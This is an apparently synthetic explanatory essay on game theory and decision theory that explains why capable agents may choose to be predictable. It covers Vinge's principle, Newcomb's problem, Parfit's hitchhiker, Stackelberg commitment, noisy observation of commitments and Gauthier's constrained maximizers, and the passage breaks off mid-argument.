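# Why capable agents may choose to make themselves predictable

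## Why greater intelligence is said to make an agent unpredictable

Game theorists and philosophers of decision use "predictability" to mean a relation between an agent and a predictor. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. A predictor is any party that forms an expectation about the agent's conduct and acts on it before seeing that conduct, or without ever seeing it. Examples include a bank deciding on a loan and a goalkeeper who dives before the striker has kicked the ball. An agent is predictable to a predictor if the predictor can form correct expectations about the conduct that matters to the predictor. The bank needs to know whether the borrower will repay, but little else about him.

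An agent may have reason to hide what it will do, as a striker does when a goalkeeper is trying to predict his shot, or to reveal it, as an honest borrower does when a bank is deciding whether he will repay a loan. Much writing about advanced artificial intelligence leaves little room for that choice, because it treats unpredictability as a consequence of intelligence, whether the agent wants it or not.

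### Vinge's principle

The idea is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. According to an account quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. *Vinge's Principle*, another entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), makes the more general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

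The supporting argument comes from chess. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won a match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. No human can play that well unaided, so no human, including its programmers, can predict its moves unaided. The programmers could still predict how the game would end. As they made the program stronger, they became more sure that it would win but less sure of its next move. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

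In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a weaker chess player, Mr. G. A spectator trying to guess either player's next move can only name the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of the result.

This kind of unpredictability differs from randomness. Arbital describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using exactly the probabilities a human observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's predictions for each move are therefore the same for both players. But a surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a bad move.

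The principle can fail in a simple, closed domain. If everyone already knows the best play, as in noughts and crosses, a stronger player cannot surprise them. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's entry on the principle adds that, given an enormous amount of time, one could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to get its exact moves. The principle therefore concerns what a weaker party can foresee by its own reasoning in the time it has.

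In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. As a rule of thumb, he expects more surprise as the gap in intelligence grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes uncertainty about a system's actions as rising with its capability.

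The proof rules out only the ability to predict all of the system's decisions, including the hard ones. Predicting a few of them does not require equal intelligence. A bank clerk can predict that a grandmaster will repay his loan without knowing how to play chess. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He also reprints dissenting views, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable.

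### The argument and its unstated premise

Philosophers have long studied what they call Newcomb-like situations, in which another party predicts an agent's choice and settles, on the strength of that prediction, what the agent stands to gain. If nobody can predict a very intelligent agent, such situations look like a puzzle it will never face. In steps:

1. A less intelligent party cannot predict what a sufficiently intelligent agent will do.
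2. The parties that such an agent deals with are all less intelligent than it is.
3. A Newcomb-like situation requires a party that can predict the agent.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent will not find itself in Newcomb-like situations.

Premise 2 could fail because the agent may meet its equals or copies of itself, but Premise 1 is more doubtful. Chess supports it because a chess player has nothing to gain from revealing the next move. Applying it to agents in general requires assuming that they do nothing to help their predictors, and many agents have good reason to help.

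The blog post *more on predicting agents* describes a toy model in which an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree *k*, and a predictor watching it can build models up to degree *j*. If *j* exceeds *k*, the predictor can in principle get everything right, but if *j* is less than *k*, it will usually make some mistakes. The post offers this as one way to think about relative intelligence. But an agent able to compute polynomials of degree 50 can also choose to act on one of degree 2, and then even a predictor limited to low-degree models can predict it.

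An older proof of unpredictability explicitly states the missing premise, that the agent wants to defeat prediction. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a person who wants above all to prove her predictor wrong, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to calculate what follows from it. She works out whatever prediction the data support and does something else, so the data never support a correct one. Scriven accepted that "the theorem does not apply" to people who lack this wish, such as a rational and benevolent man, who can be quite predictable even when they know the prediction.

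An agent determined to avoid prediction may still be predicted. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both the predictor and the avoider could finish their calculations. Each party's task grows with the amount of calculating the other does, so there may be no combination of computing resources that lets both finish. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor finishes, but an avoider who can out-compute the predictor escapes.

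### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) was the first publication to describe the situation that gave the family its name. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. She has already filled the boxes and left, and the question is whether he should take only the opaque box or both.

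Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act that would be the best news about his situation, which means taking one box. Under causal decision theory, he should pick the act with the best effects, which means taking both, because his choice can't change whether the money is there and the second box adds $1,000 either way. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) favors taking both for any predictor that could exist today.

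That dispute is about what to do after the predictor has left. The two camps disagree much less about what to do before she makes her prediction. In *Functional Decision Theory*, which proposes a rival to both theories, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out that a follower of causal decision theory would gladly commit in advance to taking one box if he had the chance, because committing at that stage helps cause the million to be there. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

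People have doubted for decades that such a predictor could exist. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who dismissed even a version with 90% accuracy as science fiction. Neal disagrees. He thinks a predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns among people to predict well enough to create the problem, though near-perfect accuracy would require simulating their thoughts. High accuracy isn't needed, since with these payoffs one-boxers do better on average once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Yampolskiy's theorem doesn't rule out such a predictor, because it permits better-than-random prediction.

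The predictor in the hitchhiker case is an ordinary driver. In the original version, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that once home he would gain nothing by paying. The driver sees this in his face and leaves him there. Parfit argues that the man cannot save himself by resolving on the spot to keep his word, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

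In Yudkowsky and Soares's deadlier version of the problem, paying the driver costs $1,000, being abandoned costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate with travellers who would pay and those who would refuse, a traveller who would pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, while one who would refuse gets it 1% of the time and loses $990,000 on average. The table shows how the average dollar outcomes in both problems change with the predictor's accuracy.

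| Predictor's accuracy | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Hitchhiker who pays | Hitchhiker who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 | −10,990 | −990,000 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 401,000 | −400,600 | −600,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 | −500,500 | −500,000 |

If the driver's predictions are only 50% accurate, the traveller who refuses to pay comes out $500 ahead, but that advantage soon reverses as her accuracy rises above chance. In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is an expert at reading honesty in faces, though the entry adds that a fairly good reader might be enough to make the problem matter. She cares whether the traveller will pay because she doesn't want the bother of chasing the money through a small claims court. A traveller who would pay has every reason to want her to read him correctly.

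### Games, equilibria and mixed strategies

Game theorists describe situations like these with payoff tables, which list what each player gets from every combination of choices. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Anna and Ben have agreed to exchange goods by post, and each can send the goods (cooperate) or keep them (defect). Each cell shows Anna's payoff first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
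|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Anna defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Anna does better by defecting either way, and so does Ben. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. It is the only one in this game, and it gives each player 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

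Now suppose Ben predicts Anna's choice and does whatever he expects her to do. If he is right with probability *p*, Anna averages 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, by cooperating, and 3(1 − *p*) by defecting. Cooperating is better for her once *p* exceeds two thirds. At 90% accuracy, she averages 1.7 by cooperating and 0.3 by defecting. But if Ben is sure that Anna will cooperate, he can get 3 by defecting. Predictability therefore helps Anna only if Ben has some reason to answer cooperation with cooperation, or has bound himself to do so. The reward gives the driver in the desert such a reason.

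In other games, a player has good reason to hide the next move. A comment on *more on predicting agents* notes that the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each of the three with equal probability. A rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. No opponent can do better than break even on average against this one. But a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each will lose to an opponent who always plays paper, by an average of a tenth of a point per round if a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one.

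### What there is to predict

Anyone can know the odds of each throw by an equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors, but nobody can predict which throw comes next. Whether others can predict an agent therefore depends on what they are trying to predict. Vinge's principle applies most strongly to a single act in a hard domain, such as the next move in a chess game.

The hitchhiker's driver needs to predict a conditional policy, which is what the man would do if he reached the city. He may never reach it, and her forecast matters most when he doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares show the same structure in a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing both boxes full. An agent who would take both will probably find one box empty, and so never make the choice she predicted.

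Often a predictor needs to know only one property of an agent's conduct, such as that it will not steal. A shopkeeper can rely on a customer not to steal without knowing what the customer will buy. Scriven observed that we can be more confident in a prediction when it claims less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes a related distinction precise for AI systems. It calls a system strongly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out every decision but one, and weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one. Weak predictability is a useful guarantee when the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. The paper's proofs assume that the system is competent and picks what it believes to be best, so here competence helps the predictor.

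An observer who only watches an agent may be unable to make even the weaker kind of prediction. In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its patients, and its operators consider using it on people who also take a drug that alters blood pressure. Two internal models fit everything anyone has seen the system do, but they favour opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer can't rule out either choice, and more data from the old patients would not help because he would need to learn something about the model itself.

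## Committing in advance to an action or a policy

The operators of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI could not tell from its past conduct which treatment it would give the new patients. They would not need to know if a lock on the drug cabinet kept the dangerous treatment out of its reach. An agent can likewise give up some of its own options before others act, which lets them foresee what it will do even if they know nothing about how it thinks. Game theorists call this a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's later conduct that one cannot, or will not, undo when the time comes. A commitment device, such as a contract, a deposit or a computer program, makes the restriction hold and lets others see that it holds.

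### Gaining by giving up options

A person choosing alone has little reason to want fewer options, unless he expects to be tempted. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this changes when other people are choosing too. They act on what they expect him to do, and he can change their expectations by making some of his own actions impossible or attaching penalties to them.

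Parfit's hitchhiker would benefit from such a restriction. The driver leaves him stranded because he will be free not to pay once he gets home. Suppose he could sign a contract in the desert that costs him $1,500 if he arrives and then withholds the $1,000 reward. Paying would then cost him less than refusing, and the driver could work that out without studying his face. The contract only makes one of his options worse, but it gets him the ride, and he never has to pay the penalty.

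The standard model of commitment comes from economics. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit it to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms deciding how much to produce. Suppose the price of a good is 12 minus the total number of units on the market, and production is free. If the firms choose at the same time, in equilibrium each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm instead commits to making 6 units and the other sees this before choosing, the second firm's best reply is to make 3. The price falls to 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the second earns 9. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the player who sees the commitment and replies the follower.

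Once the rival has settled on 3 units, the leading firm would prefer to cut its own output from 6 units to 4.5 and earn 20.25. If the rival had known that the leader was free to do this, it would not have believed that the leader would produce 6. Huck and Müller take two conditions from Schelling: the commitment must be irreversible, and the leader must have a reliable way to communicate it. The follower must also understand the commitment well enough to work out his best reply. A driver who can't read the hitchhiker's contract, or who doubts that any court would enforce it, won't give him a ride.

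A commitment doesn't have to specify one exact action. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study partial commitment, in which a leader can restrict herself to some set of actions. In the example of the two firms, the leading firm could build a plant that cannot run below 6 units. It could still make more, but against a rival making 3 units its profit falls with every unit above 6, so it would make exactly 6. The rival only needs to know that certain decisions are ruled out, which Bellot and colleagues call weak predictability.

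### A worked game

In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) explains the leader's advantage with a game in which each player has two actions. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. It gives her 1 instead of 0 against Left, and 3 instead of 2 against Right. The follower expects Up and plays Left, so each gets 1.

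Suppose instead that she can commit to Down and he can see that she has. He now gets 1 from Right and nothing from Left, so he plays Right and she gets 2. She has doubled her payoff by committing to an action that is worse for her against either of his replies. Announcing Down without committing to it would not work, because she would gain 1 by switching back to Up whichever reply he chose. He would foresee this and play Left.

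She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability that she plays Up. The follower averages *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so he plays Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader then averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. At *p* = 0.49 she averages 2.49, and her average payoff approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half.

Once *p* passes one half, the follower switches to Left and the leader's average payoff drops to *p*. Committing to 51% Up would give her 0.51, about a fifth of what she gets at 49%. A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs would be wise to stay somewhat below one half. She loses little by doing so here, since 40% Up still gives her 2.4.

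Commitment by the leader can hurt the follower, who gets 1 in the simultaneous game and 1 against a commitment to Down, but only 0.51 against the 49% mixture. In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) work out the conditions under which a follower in a two-by-two game does worse than in any equilibrium of simultaneous play.

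Leonardos and Melolidakis also examine the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which commitment helps both sides. In its usual form, two travellers each name a sum between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower sum, except that the one who named less gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so in the only equilibrium both name $2. If one traveller commits to $100, the other's best reply is $99, so the first collects $97 and the second $101. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best mixed commitment, in which a traveller commits to choosing at random with set probabilities, gives the two equal payoffs that add up to nearly the highest possible total.

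The tables don't show how a player makes a commitment binding. Conitzer notes Schelling's suggestion that theorists who include the power to commit in a game's description have, at some level, stopped studying commitment.

### Publishing the odds or publishing the draw

Committing to 49% Up differs from drawing lots first and then committing to the result, because in the second case the follower sees the result before he moves. When he sees Up, which happens 49% of the time, he plays Left and the leader gets 1. When he sees Down, he plays Right and she gets 2. Her average is 1.51, which is less than the 2 she gets by committing to Down outright. Drawing first can never beat committing to the best single action, since it only averages over commitments to single actions.

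The payoff of 2.49 depends on the follower knowing the odds and having to reply before he learns which action the leader has drawn. Nearly half the time he plays Right against Up, which he would not do if he knew she had drawn Up. The leader therefore wants him to know her policy exactly but to be largely unable to predict her next action. Security agencies have used this principle to schedule patrols.

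Committing to a lottery over actions is harder than committing to a single action. Once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Up every time and collect 3, so the commitment device has to hold her to the lottery. The follower also has to be able to check that it does. A single Up shows that she broke a promise to play Down, but it doesn't show that she broke a promise to play Up 49% of the time. The players could solve this with a lottery machine they have both inspected or a program whose code the follower can read.

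The best odds are fairly easy to find. For each of the follower's replies, Conitzer's method finds the odds that are best for the leader among those that make that reply the follower's best. For Left, she does best by always playing Up, which gives her 1. For Right, she does best by playing Up half the time, which gives her 2.5 if the follower breaks the tie in her favour. She then picks the option with the higher payoff. Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. When Conitzer wrote, nobody knew a comparably fast way to find a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game.

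The follower's task is even easier. Once the leader has published the odds that she will choose each action, he only has to compare the average payoffs of his own actions. In simultaneous play, he would have to reason about what she will do, knowing that she is reasoning about him. Publishing the odds is therefore one way for an agent to be predictable to a party that could never reproduce its thinking.

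### When it is safe to lead

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that in a two-player game a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well, in a precise sense, as she would in simultaneous play. The core of the argument is short. Take any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and let the leader commit to her part of it. The follower's part was already a best reply to hers, and it still is. So she can have her equilibrium payoff, and some other commitment may bring her more.

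If several replies are equally good for the follower, he may choose the one that hurts the leader, so von Stengel and Zamir compare ranges of payoffs. As Leonardos and Melolidakis describe the result, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. She can guarantee herself the bottom of it, and the top is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The interval shrinks to a single number in non-degenerate games, where a strategy that mixes *k* actions never leaves the other player with more than *k* best replies among his single actions. In those games, leading is at least as good for her as any Nash equilibrium or any correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

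The guarantee does not cover leaders who can commit only to a single action. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round. In two-player games like this one, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts. Leonardos and Melolidakis add that in non-degenerate games, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the reply to it already form a Nash equilibrium. So if commitment can give the leader more than any equilibrium does, her best commitment is mixed. In Conitzer's game, committing to Down gives the leader more than the equilibrium does, and the 49% mixture gives her more still.

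Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. Once the leader has committed, the remaining players face a game among themselves, which may have several equilibria, and they may settle on one that is bad for her. In simultaneous play, she might have disrupted that equilibrium by changing her action, but her commitment prevents her from doing so.

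The theorem also assumes that one particular player leads. Leonardos and Melolidakis think nobody has conclusively explained what determines the order of play, and a player who hopes to lead may find that a rival has already committed.

### How much commitment can be worth

Letchford's dissertation, *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013), measures the value of commitment as the leader's payoff with commitment divided by her payoff without it. For Conitzer's game, this ratio is 2 if she can commit only to a single action and 2.5 if she can commit to the odds of playing each action. Her payoff is therefore 25% higher when she can commit to odds.

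Each of these ratios can be arbitrarily large, even in games with two actions per player. For example, if Up gives the leader 0.01 against Left and 1 against Right, Down gives her 0 and 0.99, and the follower's payoffs are as before, then she gets 0.01 without commitment. By committing to Down she gets 0.99, which is 99 times as much, and shrinking the 0.01 payoff raises this ratio without limit. If Down gives her only 0.02 against Right, she gets 0.02 by committing to Down, but about 0.51 on average by committing to choose randomly between Up and Down with nearly equal probabilities.

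These ratios can be misleading because they depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 1 to each of the leader's payoffs in the first of these games doesn't change the strategic situation, but it lowers the ratio from 99 to just under 2. An unbounded ratio means only that a player who would otherwise get almost nothing can get something substantial.

Routing games have a more natural zero, because the payoffs are travel costs. Each player picks a path through a network, and the cost of using a link rises in proportion to the number of players on it. Letchford proves that with *n* players, commitment can divide the leader's cost by at most *n*, and that the reduction can come arbitrarily close to this limit. The limit holds because no commitment can bring her cost below what it would be on an empty network, and without commitment her cost is never more than *n* times that.

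His two-player example shows how the leader approaches the limit. Her route ends in a link that costs 1 if she is alone on it and 2 if she shares it. The follower can reach the same link by a side road for a total cost of 4.01, or take a separate road for 4.015. He chooses to share the link, which brings her total cost to 2.01. If she commits to a small detour along part of the side road, sharing costs him 4.02, so he takes the separate road. The detour adds 0.01 to her trip, but her total cost falls to 1.02.

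Letchford designed these games to be extreme, so we can learn little from them about ordinary games. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) also averages the gains from commitment over randomly drawn games. If every payoff in a two-by-two game is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, then in half of all such games the follower has one reply that is best whatever the leader does. He will play it whether or not she commits, so she gains nothing by committing.

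### When the follower may misread the commitment

Everything so far assumes that the follower sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the leader's advantage.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, shown here with the actions named as in Conitzer's game. The two games have the same structure. In Bagwell's, each of the leader's payoffs is 3 higher, and the follower still gains exactly 1 by choosing the right reply.

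| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |

When the players move simultaneously, they choose Up and Left and get 4 each. A leader whose move is perfectly visible commits to Down and gets 5. In a third case, the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, which is correct 99% of the time.

The leader cannot play Down for certain in equilibrium. In equilibrium the follower's expectations are correct, so he would be sure of Down before the signal arrived. If the signal indicated Up, he would attribute it to the 1% error rate and play Right anyway. The leader could then get 6 by switching to Up. Playing Up for certain is an equilibrium, because a follower who is sure of Up ignores any signal of Down and plays Left, and the leader can then do no better than Up. This is the only equilibrium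 in which neither player randomises, and it gives her 4, the same as if she had never had the chance to move first.

The same argument works if the signal is correct 99.99% of the time. Perfect observation is a special case because the follower can't attribute seeing Up to an error, so he has to change his mind.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends crucially on ignoring mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. With a signal that is 99% accurate, the leader plays Down 99% of the time and Up the other 1%. A signal of Up is then equally likely to be a true report of a rare Up or a false report of a common Down. The follower is indifferent between his replies and plays Right 49% of the time. After a signal of Down he always plays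 Right. His response to signals of Up is just harsh enough to leave her indifferent between her two actions, and she averages 4.99. Because she sometimes really does play Up, he has a reason to pay attention.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, give general formulas for this equilibrium, from which the following figures come.

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays Down | Follower plays Right after a signal of Up | Leader's average payoff |
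|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 |

Turocy's calculations show that the equilibrium lasts until the accuracy falls to three quarters, so if the players reach it, the leader's advantage shrinks gradually as noise increases. But they may instead reach a third equilibrium, in which she plays Down only 1% of the time and her payoff averages about 4.01.

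Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two established theories of how rational players choose among equilibria, and the result selects the mixed equilibrium close to the leader's outcome. Oechssler and Schlag study populations of players who learn from experience or copy whoever did well, and most of their models allow or select the outcome with no advantage. Each player strictly loses by deviating from that outcome, whereas the mixed equilibrium requires indifferent players to keep to exactly the right odds. In one class of models with occasional random experimentation, the outcome with no advantage prevails in the long run whenever the population is larger than one divided by the error rate, which means more than 100 players at a 1% error rate. Only one of their processes, in which players in an infinite population continuously adopt best replies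 to current play, always leads to the leader's outcome, and they call its informational assumptions "somewhat unrealistic".

Bagwell's conclusion also depends on the leader never making a mistake. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 paper by Adolph, who showed that the advantage returns if players sometimes slip when carrying out their strategies. When slips are more common than false signals, a signal of Up probably means that the leader played Up, so the follower has good reason to believe it. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) prove in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except for unusual payoffs, adding a little noise always approximately preserves at least one of the outcomes of the game without noise, though it may eliminate others.

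### An experiment with sealed envelopes

Huck and Müller studied the question in an experiment with economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their game had the same structure as Bagwell's, with payoffs in German marks. Down followed by Right paid the leader 4.80 and the follower 2.40, while Up followed by Left paid the leader 3.20 and the follower 4.80. No outcome paid both players the same amount, which was meant to limit the influence of fairness concerns.

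Three groups of 40 students each played a different version, with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise. Half of each group were leaders and half were followers. Everyone kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. Another 22 students later played ten rounds with 10% noise.

In the noisy versions, the leader wrote her choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips decided whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower wrote his reply on the sealed envelope and could open it only after all the followers had decided. The table gives the number of leaders who chose Down.

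| Version | Leaders | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20 | 15 | 17 | 14 | – |
| 1% noise | 20 | 13 | 18 | 19 | – |
| 10% noise | 20 | 7 | 9 | 14 | – |
| 10% noise, longer session | 11 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Bagwell's prediction has some support in the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders did not choose Down. With experience, leaders chose Down more often. By the fifth round with 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose Down, and 18 of them got the reply they wanted.

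The followers' behaviour explains why. They treated the signal as if it were the move itself, whereas in Bagwell's equilibrium they would have ignored it and always played Left. In the noisy versions, they saw a signal of Down 212 times and played Left only 16 times (7.5%), slightly less often than when Down was fully visible (10.4%). Against such followers, a leader does better with Down, averaging 4.48 marks compared with 3.52 for Up even with 10% noise, and the leaders seem to have discovered this.

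The oddest result came in the version without noise, where six of the 20 leaders chose Up in the last round even though leading should have been easiest there. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom. They could trace only three of the 23 choices of Up in that version to a bad experience with Down. They also mention a wish to even out earnings as a possible reason. In the longer session, two students who nearly always chose Up said that it felt less risky.

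The results are strong evidence against the prediction that noise destroys the advantage, at least among people who have had a few rounds to learn. They are weaker evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' final choices are statistically compatible with it, but the samples are small, and followers saw a signal of Up too rarely to establish whether they were mixing in the proportions it predicts. The data would have looked much the same if followers had simply believed what was on the envelope.

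### When looking has a price

A follower may be able to see the leader's move perfectly, but only by spending money or other resources. A firm might need to hire someone to find out a rival's output, and a predictor might need computing time to simulate an agent. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, having to spend even a small amount leaves the players with the same equilibrium payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. Their results cover the usual models of firms that choose quantities or prices.

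In the example of the two firms, if the rival is sure that the leader has fixed her output at 6, he has no reason to pay to check, and he makes 3 units without looking. But then the leader does better to make 4.5. The rival can foresee this, so he no longer believes she will make 6, and the firms end up back at 4 units each. The more certain he is that she will keep her commitment, the less he gains by verifying it, and without verification she has no incentive to keep it. A device that physically prevents her from changing course does not solve this problem if he must pay to find out whether she has used it.

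In games with only a few actions, the leader can still keep her advantage when looking at her move lowers the follower's payoff. Suppose that looking lowers it by 0.02 in Bagwell's game. In one equilibrium, the leader plays Down 98% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and plays Right whenever he hasn't looked. Looking gains him 1 in the 2% of cases where she has played Up, which exactly offsets the loss. If she plays Up, she gets 6 when he doesn't look and 4 when he does, for an average of 5, the same as she gets from Down. She keeps her whole advantage because he looks often enough to deter her from playing Up more often.

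Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. They use models such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes err. Looking at the leader's action is worthwhile for the follower because she sometimes errs. She has a reason to keep to her commitment because he sometimes looks even when a fully rational player would not.

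## Adopting a disposition that others can read

A lock, a contract or a deposit constrains an agent from outside, and other people have to inspect it before it does any good. Often they rely on the agent's character instead, as a woman does when she leaves her house keys with a neighbour for a fortnight. Character in this sense is a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. If others can read an agent's disposition, the agent may get the benefits of a commitment without a device to enforce it.

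The philosopher David Gauthier gave this idea its best-known treatment in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to develop moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice, as he explained in his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983). To do that, he had to show that people who care only about their own aims still have reason to limit how they pursue them.

### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

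David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but neither feels any kindness for the other. Once the first farmer has his corn in, he will gain nothing by helping his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as a version of that game in which the players move one after the other.

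Hume's farmers are what Gauthier calls straightforward maximizers, who always do what they expect will best serve their own aims, even if that means breaking a promise. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements if she expects the others to keep them too. Gauthier also requires the terms to be roughly fair, a condition that is automatically met in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) reduces the definition to a test, by which a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if she expects more from cooperating than she would get if nobody cooperated.

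Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and cooperating with a defector 0. If a conditional cooperator thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *x*, she expects 2*x*/3 from cooperating. She cooperates when *x* is above one half, because she then expects more than the 1/3 she would get from mutual defection. She does this even though she knows that defecting would always give her an expected 1/3 more. If she expects her partner to defect, she defects like anyone else.

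According to Gauthier, an agent can do better by regularly passing up gains because constrained maximizers and straightforward maximizers get different opportunities. Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's disposition and that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. Write *u″* for the payoff from mutual cooperation and *u′* for the payoff from mutual defection. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so he always gets *u′*. A constrained maximizer gets *u″* from her own kind and *u′* from the rest, for an average of *ru″* + (1 − *r*)*u′*. This is higher than *u′* if there is even one other constrained maximizer for her to meet. Darwall, in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), makes the general complaint that people who accept the theory that one should always maximize are likely to do worse, by that theory's own standard, than people who accept a different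 one.

The argument has a gap even when agents can read each other's dispositions perfectly. When two constrained maximizers meet, each knows that the other will cooperate if she expects cooperation in return. Mintoff points out that this doesn't settle whether either will cooperate, because each may wait for the other to go first. Redefining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers removes the waiting, but it makes the definition circular, so nobody could use it to recognise one.

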